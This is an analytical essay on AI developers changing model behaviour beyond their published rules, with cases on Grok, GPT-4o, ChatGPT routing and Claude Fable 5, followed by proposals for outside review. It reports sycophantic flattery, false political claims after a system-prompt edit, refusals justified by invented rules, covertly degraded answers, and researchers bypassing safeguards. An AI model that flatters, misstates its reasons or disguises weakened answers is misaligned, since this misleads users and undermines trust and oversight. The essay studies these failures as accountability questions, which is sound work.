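xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a version of its Grok chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, an episode that Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalled when something similar happened in May. Someone had added an instruction to Grok's system prompt. Users found it, and xAI blamed an employee who had made the change without approval.

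Someone edited the prompt again at about 3:15 am Pacific time on May 14, according to an xAI statement reprinted by Neowin (2025). For several hours, Grok made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed because the claims were so out of place, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. In a passage quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that the edit instructed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" and "violated xAI's internal policies and core values".

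xAI did not name the person or publish the wording of the edit. Some users got Grok to produce what looked like the instruction, but chatbots often make such things up.

Neither edit clearly departed from a published text, because xAI had not yet published Grok's prompts and doesn't seem to have had a public specification for Grok. The May edit violated internal policies, so outsiders had to take xAI's word that nobody in charge had approved it. If xAI was right, both edits were failures to control its own staff, which is a different problem from executives giving themselves a power that their rules don't mention.

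xAI was still responsible for fixing the problem, and it had already had one warning. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that the company gave the same explanation both times. In May, the person who edited the prompt bypassed an existing review process. xAI promised further checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and it began posting its prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. For the first time, users could compare Grok's behavior with a published prompt. But this only helps if the posted prompt is the one Grok is using, and an employee who can get an edit past reviewers might also keep it off GitHub.

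### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it "noticeably more sycophantic". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 after many users complained. By the next day, it had removed the update for free users and expected to finish removing it for paying users within hours, according to The Decoder (2025).

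OpenAI's main explanation was that its training had given too much weight to the "thumbs up" button. People tend to approve of answers that please them, so a model that learns from their approval may learn to please. The system prompt may also have contributed. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the withdrawal and found wording in the earlier version that could have encouraged flattery.

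The published text was clear in the case of GPT-4o. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had "an entire section on how the model shouldn't be sycophantic". He was concerned that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals were so different from the ones OpenAI wanted. GPT-4o had plainly departed from the Spec, but OpenAI had not decided that it should.

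OpenAI did decide to release the update, though, and has explained why. By its account, its standard tests had looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' impressions. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to tell users about such updates in future.

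OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mostly listed remedies, such as changing its training and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. The software developer Simon Willison found it thin. Willison (2025) was pleased with the longer account, which he compared to a good report on a service outage. It described how OpenAI makes and tests its updates. GPT-4o had already had five major updates since its launch.

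Unlike Grok's users, ChatGPT's users could point to a public rule and say the model was breaking it. OpenAI never argued that the behavior was acceptable, and it withdrew the update within days. The specification worked about as well as one can after a training failure, but OpenAI had every reason to cooperate because it wanted the same thing as its critics.

### Reminders in long Claude conversations

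In 2025, some people having long conversations with Claude began to notice that its displayed reasoning (the text a model produces before its answer) referred to instructions they had not written. In copies that users posted online, the instructions told Claude to look out for the person's wellbeing, avoid emojis and never open a reply by calling a question good or fascinating. Codependent AI, a blog about AI companions, says the consumer app silently added this text to the end of the user's message once a conversation passed a certain length or a classifier (an automated filter) flagged something. The blog still described the practice as current after February 2026.

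The evidence comes mostly from users' blogs, so it is weaker than for the other cases and gives little indication of how often this happened. *The Long Conversation Problem*, an essay on Substack, quotes a user whose long conversations all turned into discussions of "how annoying the long conversation reminders are". The essay describes this as a complete failure of the product, a strong conclusion given that the evidence comes from people who were annoyed enough to write about it.

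A reminder of this kind is a deliberate company policy, and Anthropic's reason for it was understandable, since models tend to follow their instructions less reliably as a conversation grows. Some of the content was also already public. Anthropic had been publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps since 2024, and parts of the reminder, including the line against opening with praise, repeated instructions in those prompts. Users had less reason to expect that Anthropic would attach new instructions to their own messages partway through a conversation.

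This looks more like an ordinary use of the company's power to instruct its model than a departure from a published text. Anthropic's current constitution did not exist until January 2026. Still, the case shows that a published system prompt may reveal little about the instructions a model receives an hour later.

### Switching models in sensitive conversations

ChatGPT subscribers can choose which model they use, and in 2025 many were attached to GPT-4o. In late September, some found that ChatGPT was sending certain messages to a different model even when they had chosen GPT-4o. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's investigation, dates the discovery to September 27 and identifies the other model as "gpt-5-chat-safety", a name OpenAI had not documented.

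Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied the next day that OpenAI had started testing a "safety routing system" for sensitive and emotional topics (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The system switched models one message at a time, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when asked. Turley said the goal was "to always deliver answers aligned with our Model Spec".

OpenAI had given some warning, as the user acknowledges in their analysis, in a September 2 blog post about routing conversations that showed "acute distress". But The Decoder noted that Turley's description was broader. Someone can talk about an emotional topic, such as a divorce or a parent's death, without being in acute distress. A reader of the September 2 post would have expected OpenAI to intervene in a crisis, but probably not to replace the chosen model in a sad conversation.

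Users complained mainly about a lack of choice and notice. One user, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, objected to "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". A short label on each rerouted answer would have addressed much of this and been easy to add. Some vulnerable people might have been upset to learn that their message had set off a safety system, but OpenAI does not seem to have given that as its reason for leaving out a label.

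OpenAI kept the router. In an October document on user safety, OpenAI (2025) wrote that mental health experts had guided the work. The company had also begun sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, when a user had selected a model that doesn't reason at length.

Unlike the Grok edits, OpenAI's switching of models was company policy, and a senior executive defended it in public. It did not clearly depart from the Model Spec, which contains no promise that the model a user picks will be the one that replies. OpenAI was relying on its general power to run its product. The better complaint is that OpenAI went further than its September 2 description and told users this only after they had worked it out.

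### Claude Code in early 2026

For about two months in early 2026, programmers who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained that its work was getting worse. Many suspected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the model. In April the company published a report in which it confirmed the decline but said the models had not changed, and attributed the worse results to three separate problems in the surrounding software (summarized in Willison 2026).

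One of them began on March 26. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, so that the session would resume faster. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude forgot what it had been doing and repeated itself.

Anthropic made the March 26 change deliberately but did not intend its main effect, so the case falls somewhere between a policy and an accident. No published text covered it, since the constitution is about the model and not the software around it. Users could tell that something was wrong but could not find out what, and for weeks they could not show that the problem was real.

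### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a few vetted partners because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had additional safeguards so that the company could sell it to everyone.

Anthropic described these safeguards at length in its launch announcement. When classifiers detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead. The company admitted that it had set the classifiers cautiously and that they would catch some harmless requests. But it promised, "Users will be informed whenever this occurs."

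Anthropic also restricted help with developing advanced AI models. The announcement did not mention this restriction, which Anthropic had disclosed in a paragraph of the 319-page system card. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), people who asked for such help would get a deliberately weakened answer with no sign that anything was missing. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

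The original paragraph, quoted by Willison (2026), stated that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and named three possible methods. Anthropic might modify the prompt before the model received it. It might use steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it generates an answer. Or it might use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behavior by training a small number of additional weights.

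Anthropic restricted this help because it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical barrier would stop the people most willing to ignore the terms. This explains why Anthropic wanted to limit the help, but not why it did so secretly. Presumably it thought people who saw a refusal would rephrase the request until they got through.

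Users learned of the policy within hours of the release by reading the system card. The policy affected so little traffic that they might never have discovered it from the answers alone. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own research while holding everyone else back. Researchers who usually sided with Anthropic on safety also criticized the policy.

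The next day, Anthropic told Fortune and Wired that it would make the safeguards visible. It apologized in the statement that Willison (2026) reproduced: "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right." It also warned that the new safeguards might block more harmless requests while it refined them. Willison welcomed the visibility but would have preferred that the company drop the restriction altogether.

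On June 11, Anthropic replaced the paragraph. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) now states that requests for help with frontier AI development go to an Opus model in the Claude apps, and that the user is notified. Developers who connect to Claude directly are refused and told why, unless they have arranged for another model to take over. A dated changelog at the front records the change, which is good practice, but it only summarizes the old policy, so anyone who wants the original wording has to find a copy that someone else saved.

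The card still describes the original version in a section on model welfare. Early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5, and Anthropic says that the version it launched did not increase the distress. During development, before Anthropic told its customers about the policy, its staff also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed the models. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic considered the main ones resolved before the launch.

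Whether this departed from a published text depends on which text is used. Unlike the router's full scope, the policy was not secret, because Anthropic disclosed it on the day it took effect. The terms of service supported some kind of restriction. The promise to inform users, read strictly, applied only to the topics in the launch announcement.

The hidden safeguard is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, because it made Claude answer in ways that the constitution rules out. Anthropic asks Claude to be open when it declines to help, and treats passing off a watered-down answer as a full one as a form of dishonesty. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, even if a business that builds on Claude would rather it didn't.

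Someone reading Claude's answer cannot tell whether the model or its developer held something back. Anthropic could reply that those rules govern Claude's choices, and that here the company was altering Claude from outside, but that distinction matters little to the reader. Anthropic also describes the constitution as the final authority over its other guidance and training. This is the clearest of these cases of a company deliberately adopting a policy that conflicted with its own published text.

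### The order from the US government

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so the company suspended both models for everyone.

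The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards, prompting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the danger, reporting that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others with access to Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

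Anthropic nevertheless worked closely with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic told users that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and that whenever it blocked a request, they would be notified and Opus 4.8 would answer instead.

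The suspension followed an order with legal force and was not Anthropic's choice, so it would be odd to blame the company because its constitution did not mention such a step. Anthropic announced the suspension, gave the reason and published a long explanation when the suspension ended. The new classifier, which came out of negotiations over the controls, was less clearly compulsory, and only the parties know how freely Anthropic agreed to it.

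Their descriptions of the outcome also differ. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's post describes a narrower change to one cybersecurity safeguard. Lutnick may have been speaking loosely. But if the government had asked for anything else, such as different answers on a political subject, users would have had to rely on the government or Anthropic to disclose it.

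### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic handled a similar restriction more openly on November 9, 2026, when it again released one underlying model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can use Fable 5.2 because it has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which costs the same, through one of two verification programs.

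Anthropic was withholding abilities that the model had, as it did with the hidden limits in June. But a biologist who finds Fable 5.2 unhelpful can read that Anthropic restricts it in her field, then apply for the other version or take her work to another company. In June, a programmer who got a weakened answer might have spent days trying to fix code that Fable 5 could have written properly.

The announcement leaves Anthropic to decide which applicants qualify and when a safeguard applies, and the company can define the latter very broadly. When Fable 5 first came out, Anthropic diverted most questions about biology and chemistry to the older model, and disclosed that it was doing so.

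## The Board's reasoning applied to AI developers

In March 2026, the Oversight Board asked 10 language models to criticize governments around the world, and it published the results that July in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*. The study grew out of the Board's cases on governments that press social media companies to remove posts. The Board wanted to know whether a country's laws against criticizing its rulers also affect what a model will write for someone living elsewhere.

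### Rules that did not seem to exist

The models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Oversight Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place it picked four targets, including a named leader and the government as a whole. It gave each model seven requests about every target and repeated each request five times. Two requests were for political criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical poem), and the others were for yes-or-no opinions or for material about violence against the authorities. Some attempts failed for technical reasons, which left the Board with 13,524 responses.

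The models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and poems criticizing the rulers of the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The Board sent all the requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal. It found no significant gap for the other requests. For both groups, the models refused 41% of the requests for opinions and more than 90% of the requests involving violence. So the models were less willing to help people criticize the rulers of restrictive places, though they weren't warier of those places in every respect.

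The Oversight Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were almost nine times as high for the restrictive places, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the confidence interval ran from about three to 27. Taiwan, which protects speech well, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. China's sensitivity about Taiwan may explain that better than Taiwan's own laws do.

The finding closest to the Trump case is that models sometimes justified a refusal by citing "explicit rules that, as far as we could tell, did not exist". Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4, refused all five requests for a protest flyer about each of Xi Jinping of China, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. It also refused four of five for each of the presidents of Turkey and Taiwan. In one refusal about Turkey's president, it wrote that it couldn't make flyers targeting world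 leaders and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III.

If Anthropic had such a rule, Claude applied it selectively, which is one of the dangers the legality requirement is meant to prevent. If there was no such rule, Claude gave users a false reason. In either case, someone organizing a protest in Brisbane against the Chinese government would have got no flyer and a misleading explanation.

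But this differs from Facebook's conduct in that executives decided to suspend Trump indefinitely, while no one at Anthropic may have decided anything about Xi. The Board warned that a model's account of its own reasons is unreliable, and said it could not determine what had caused the differences. They might come from biases in the training data, later training that shapes a model's behavior, deliberate restrictions, or a mixture of these. The Board suspected that the weaker patterns came from the data and the more consistent ones from later training.

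The study also has limits, which the Board acknowledged. It tested the models through the interfaces that software developers use, with the cloud providers' extra safety filters turned off, so the results may differ from what people see in a chatbot. It used only English, and the companies may have since changed how their models respond. Meta, which funds the Board, made one of the models. The Board said that it had commissioned an independent review and that Meta had no role in the research.

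The Board found that outsiders can learn little from a refusal, though it did not find any company breaking its published rules. It called on AI companies to publish policies on how they respond when governments demand restrictions that violate human rights, and to disclose how such requests have affected their models. It also wanted them to give users a specific notice when a law, a company policy or government pressure influences an answer. Since 2024, Meta has similarly told users when it removes a post at a government's request.

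A company can give that notice only if it knows the cause. When Meta removes a post for a government, it has the request on file. But when a model refuses to criticize a king because of a pattern it learned from its training data, no one knows the reason at the time. For such cases, the Board recommended that companies look for unintended restrictions at every stage of development and correct them.

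### Questions for a deliberate change

The 2021 ruling is more useful when a company changes a model on purpose. Its reasoning can be turned into seven questions:

- Does a published rule name this measure?
- What triggers it?
- What ends it?
- What is its aim?
- Would something milder do?
- Who is told, and when?
- When will the company review it?

The questions about the rule, the trigger and the ending come from the legality requirement. The questions about the aim and milder measures come from the rest of the three-part test. The last two come from the Board's recommendations to Facebook and its later principles on account bans.

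People must also be able to find and understand a published rule. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany argues that if Anthropic thought its constitution was inaccessible to the public, it should have written a version better suited to users. This is a fair complaint, because Anthropic wrote the document mainly for Claude. A short summary of what Claude will not do and what Anthropic may change without notice would serve most users better than 80 pages on Claude's character.

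#### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5's secretly weakened help with AI development fails most of the questions. Anthropic did describe the measure in the system card, which is more than Facebook had done for indefinite suspensions. But the constitution ruled out such answers, so a user who read both documents would have found that they contradicted each other.

Requests for help with frontier AI development triggered the safeguard. A programmer could recognize that subject, but because the safeguard was invisible, couldn't tell whether a particular request had triggered it. Anthropic does not seem to have announced a condition for ending the safeguard or a date for reviewing it.

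The stated aim, public safety, is legitimate unless it was a pretext for protecting Anthropic's lead, as critics suspected. Their suspicion is hard to test because the restriction would serve both purposes and outsiders can't see which one motivated the company.

The question about milder measures is easier to answer. Anthropic made the limits visible within two days and kept the restriction itself, so the secrecy was probably unnecessary. The hidden limits may have been more precise, since Anthropic warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests. But while the limits were hidden, programmers working on AI could not know whether to trust an answer.

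#### The safeguards Anthropic announced

The restrictions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that Anthropic announced with Fable 5 do much better by the Board's standards. The announcement named the subjects and promised users a notice whenever an older model answered instead. The aim was to prevent serious misuse, and an answer from an older model is milder than a refusal. The switch applied to particular requests, so unlike a suspension, it needed no end date.

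The classifiers were too broad, and Anthropic did not commit to reconsidering them by a set date. Diverting most questions about biology and chemistry must have caught a great many students. The verification programs for Mythos 5.2 address part of this criticism.

The two cases differ mostly in whether the user knew about the restriction. A developer could therefore pass nearly all of these questions while restricting a great deal, as long as it did so openly. The question about milder measures is the only real check on a restriction that is open but excessive, and it is also the hardest for outsiders to judge. A biologist can see that Fable 5 has declined to answer her, but not what would have happened if Anthropic had set the classifier less cautiously.

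### The appeal to a general power

A developer might try to answer the first question for every change at once by citing a general power, such as OpenAI's power to add system messages or Anthropic's power to give Claude unpublished guidelines. Facebook could have cited its suspension clause in the same way.

The Board's decisions on accounts suggest how far such a defense should go. The Board did not treat the suspension clause as enough to justify an indefinite penalty, but in 2026 it accepted the loosely defined power to ban an account for one "egregious" violation when the violation was a death threat. A general power therefore seems enough when anyone who had read the rules could have predicted its use.

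Suppose OpenAI discovered overnight that a certain phrase got its model to explain how to make a nerve agent, and blocked the phrase with a hidden instruction. This would not surprise readers of the Model Spec, which prohibits contributing to catastrophic risks. But if OpenAI used a hidden instruction to make the model avoid discussing a candidate's record before an election, its general power to add system messages would not justify it.

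OpenAI's pledge about objectivity and system messages rules out something close to the second case, at least in its own products. Facebook's suspension clause had no comparable exception. A reserved power with stated exceptions is better than one without any, but users usually can't read the system messages, so they have to trust the company to respect the exceptions.

### How far the comparison holds

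Facebook was punishing a person, whereas a developer that alters a model is changing its own product. When Claude declines to discuss a virus, for example, no one is being punished. Much of the argument about Trump concerned what he deserved and how to deter others, and that part has no equivalent for AI developers changing their models.

Users still have an interest in what they can receive. Article 19 protects people who seek and receive information as well as those who speak, and in 2021 the Board gave weight to the people who wanted to hear from Trump. Suzanne Nossel, a member of the Oversight Board writing in her own name, argued that Claude limits the user's right to receive information if it refuses a political question or gives a "safe" non-answer. Claude should then be able to explain why, and whether a less restrictive answer was available.

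Users' interest in receiving information is real but weaker than Trump's interest in keeping his account. No other company can supply the audience a person loses with an account, but a user who gets a poor answer can ask another model. Grok 4 Fast, for example, refused none of the Board's requests for flyers and poems. But people will look elsewhere only if they know that something is missing, and many use models inside another business's product and may not know which company's model is answering. This interest therefore supports a duty to notify users more strongly than it supports limits on what a developer may restrict.

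The Board's own results also count against Nossel's remedy. If Claude can invent a policy about world leaders, users can't put much trust in its explanation of a refusal. The company should write the notice in advance, and it should come from the system that applied the restriction, such as the classifier that diverted a question.

Developers also change their models far more often than Facebook changed its penalties. Retraining can alter a model's answers in ways nobody planned. Developers could not write a rule for every difference, and publishing so many rules would not help readers.

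The questions should therefore apply only to deliberate changes that are significant for users, which is roughly the threshold OpenAI already uses. For accidental changes, it makes more sense to ask whether the company looks for them and, when it finds one, says whether the model or the text is at fault. The distinction can shift as a company learns more. A developer that didn't know its model was reluctant to criticize certain rulers had made no decision about it, but one that has read the figures the Board published in July and leaves the reluctance in place has made something closer to a choice.

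The need to hide safeguards from people who would get around them is a harder problem. After the ruling, Facebook disclosed most of what it had kept secret about strikes, but people who learn to avoid a 30-day block do much less damage than people who learn to extract instructions for a weapon from an AI model.

Still, a company can reveal that a safeguard exists without revealing how it works. Anthropic says publicly that Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in biology, and does not have to list the words that trigger them. But an attacker who sees a notice learns that the system caught the last attempt, and can then rephrase it. For a few very dangerous subjects, it may be right to omit the notice and have a regulator or another outsider check the safeguard in confidence. The EU's AI Office already receives system prompts under the code of practice. An exception for those subjects would not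 have covered the hidden limits on Fable 5, which applied to ordinary research and programming as well as to anything dangerous.

#### Emergencies

A developer may also have to act before it has written a rule, as the Board accepted in Facebook's case. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it, and few would argue that it should have written a policy first.

The Board's recommendation for crises also suits AI developers. A company can act immediately as long as it sets a date to review its action. Without foreseeing the emergency, it could publish in advance who may order an emergency change, how soon it will tell users, and how many days may pass before the review. Sometimes a condition can replace the date. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June, for example, ended the day after the government lifted its export controls.

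It is harder to decide what should happen if the date passes and the company has done nothing, as happened when Trump's two-year suspension ran out. The natural default for a suspended user is to restore the account, but the same default could be dangerous for a model, because an emergency fix that lapsed automatically might bring back the problem it was meant to solve.

A safer default would be disclosure. If the company missed its own deadline for renewing the measure and giving reasons, it would have to tell users which subject the measure affects. This is weaker than an expiry date, since the company could keep renewing the measure for years. But it would have to give a reason each time, and others could compare those reasons with what they know.

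### Who could hold a developer to its text

The largest difference is that the Board could order Facebook to replace Trump's penalty within six months, while no AI developer has given an outside body that kind of power. Anyone can ask OpenAI or Anthropic the seven questions, but the companies don't have to answer them.

Several people connected with the Board think that AI companies should create a similar body. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both Board members, draw the comparison most directly in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They concede that moderating posts is different from governing AI, but argue that the problem of restraining a powerful private company is the same. They want overseers who publish their reasons, whose decisions bind the company, and whose funding it cannot take back. These overseers would apply standards that the company can't change whenever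 it finds them inconvenient.

Yoshino and Lemos measured Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, against this standard. They called it "genuinely innovative" but objected that its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve for only one year, and shareholders can override it in ways that few people understand. By July, directors the trust had appointed made up a majority of Anthropic's board. Even a stronger trust would do a different job from the Oversight Board's. Appointing directors influences who runs the company, but someone who thinks Anthropic has departed from its constitution needs a body that will examine the particular change and publish a conclusion.

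Outside standards may be harder to find for AI developers than they were for Facebook, which had committed to human rights principles before the Board ruled. A comment published by the University of Oxford (2026) expresses regret that Anthropic's 2026 constitution dropped the 2023 version's reference to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That would make it harder for a reviewer to criticize the constitution itself, but it matters less for checking whether the company has followed it.

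The Board's experience is relevant, but its members have a reason to describe it favorably, because the Board wants to expand its work. Co-chair Carozza (2026) announced in *What We’re Working on Next* that the Board was ready to apply its experience to new problems, particularly AI and young people. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* reported that the Board still hoped to work with companies other than Meta. According to AInauten's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, a summary of later reporting by Engadget, Meta had so far declined to allow this. Yoshino and Lemos wrote that Meta had adopted about 75% of the Board's recommendations in whole or in part, by the Board's own count. But Facebook's replies in 2021 showed that a company can call a recommendation implemented without changing much.

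*Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) rejects the Board as a model and argues that "by and large, it failed", mainly because it reviewed too little of Meta's moderation. The Board had decided fewer than 250 cases in five years, while Meta made hundreds of billions of moderation decisions, and each ruling applied only to posts with "identical content with parallel context". Darmon and Reed also blame the Board's part-time members and its position outside the company, which they think limited it to recommendations that Meta could refuse.

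That last claim is wrong about the Board's decisions on posts, which bind Meta, and about its order to replace Trump's penalty. The complaint about scale is stronger, but it concerns individual posts. A ruling on a general measure doesn't need to be repeated millions of times. For example, one case led Facebook to write a new set of penalties that applied to every public figure.

Darmon and Reed would put a court inside each AI company instead. Users could flag an answer with a button, software would sort the complaints, and five to seven full-time staff would choose the important ones. The staff would invite public comments and publish reasoned opinions. The company would use those opinions to train its next model, so one ruling could affect how the model handled many similar cases. Marginal Revolution's *My recent visit to Anthropic* (2026) recounts related advice that the economist Tyler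 Cowen gave the company. He urged it to borrow more from case law and to have a final board of human adjudicators that would work like an independent judiciary.

An internal court could be very good at interpreting vague passages in a constitution, but it is less suited to the problem the Board faced in 2021. Darmon and Reed designed it mainly to interpret rules for the model, whereas the hidden limits on Fable 5 came from a decision by the company. Users could not have flagged the weakened answers, because they had no way of recognizing them. The judges would also be employees ruling on a policy their own managers had approved. Darmon and Reed leave open the possibility of choosing members from outside the company, which would help with this last problem. Cowen's comparison with an independent judiciary also suggests choosing outsiders.

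They also mention private outside bodies, set up in Europe in response to the EU's Digital Services Act, that handle many more disputes than the Board. One of them, User Rights, reviews several thousand cases a year and gives detailed explanations, so an independent reviewer need not be slow. But these bodies deal with disputes over content moderation, where a user can point to a specific post or account.

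#### The auditors under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) is the nearest thing to outside review that the large American developers have accepted. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

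According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed in December that each would hire its auditor by December 31 and have minimum standards for its controls in place by January 31, 2027. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The commitments remain voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

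If a company gave an auditor its system messages, classifier settings and training records, the auditor could find out whether a refusal came from a hidden instruction or from an accident of training. Users, journalists and the Oversight Board don't have this access, and the Board could not answer that question in its study.

But the accord does not clearly ask for this. The controls it describes cover dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and alignment, which usually means whether a model does what its developer intends. The hidden limits on Fable 5 did what Anthropic intended, so an alignment audit might have passed them. To catch such limits, an auditor would have to compare the company's intentions with its published text.

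The accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could assess controls it helped design, or agree to a scope so narrow that a favorable report means little. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gaps are real. Facebook's charter for the Board at least protected members from being removed over their content decisions. An auditor that the company can decline to rehire has less protection unless the contract provides it.

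An auditor's finding also would not have the force of the Board's order to Facebook. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own directors, who can require changes but may prefer to keep the matter private. A developer could make the arrangement much more useful by adding its model specification to the auditor's scope and publishing the findings, including any deliberate change the specification did not provide for. The commitments the White House published in December require neither step.
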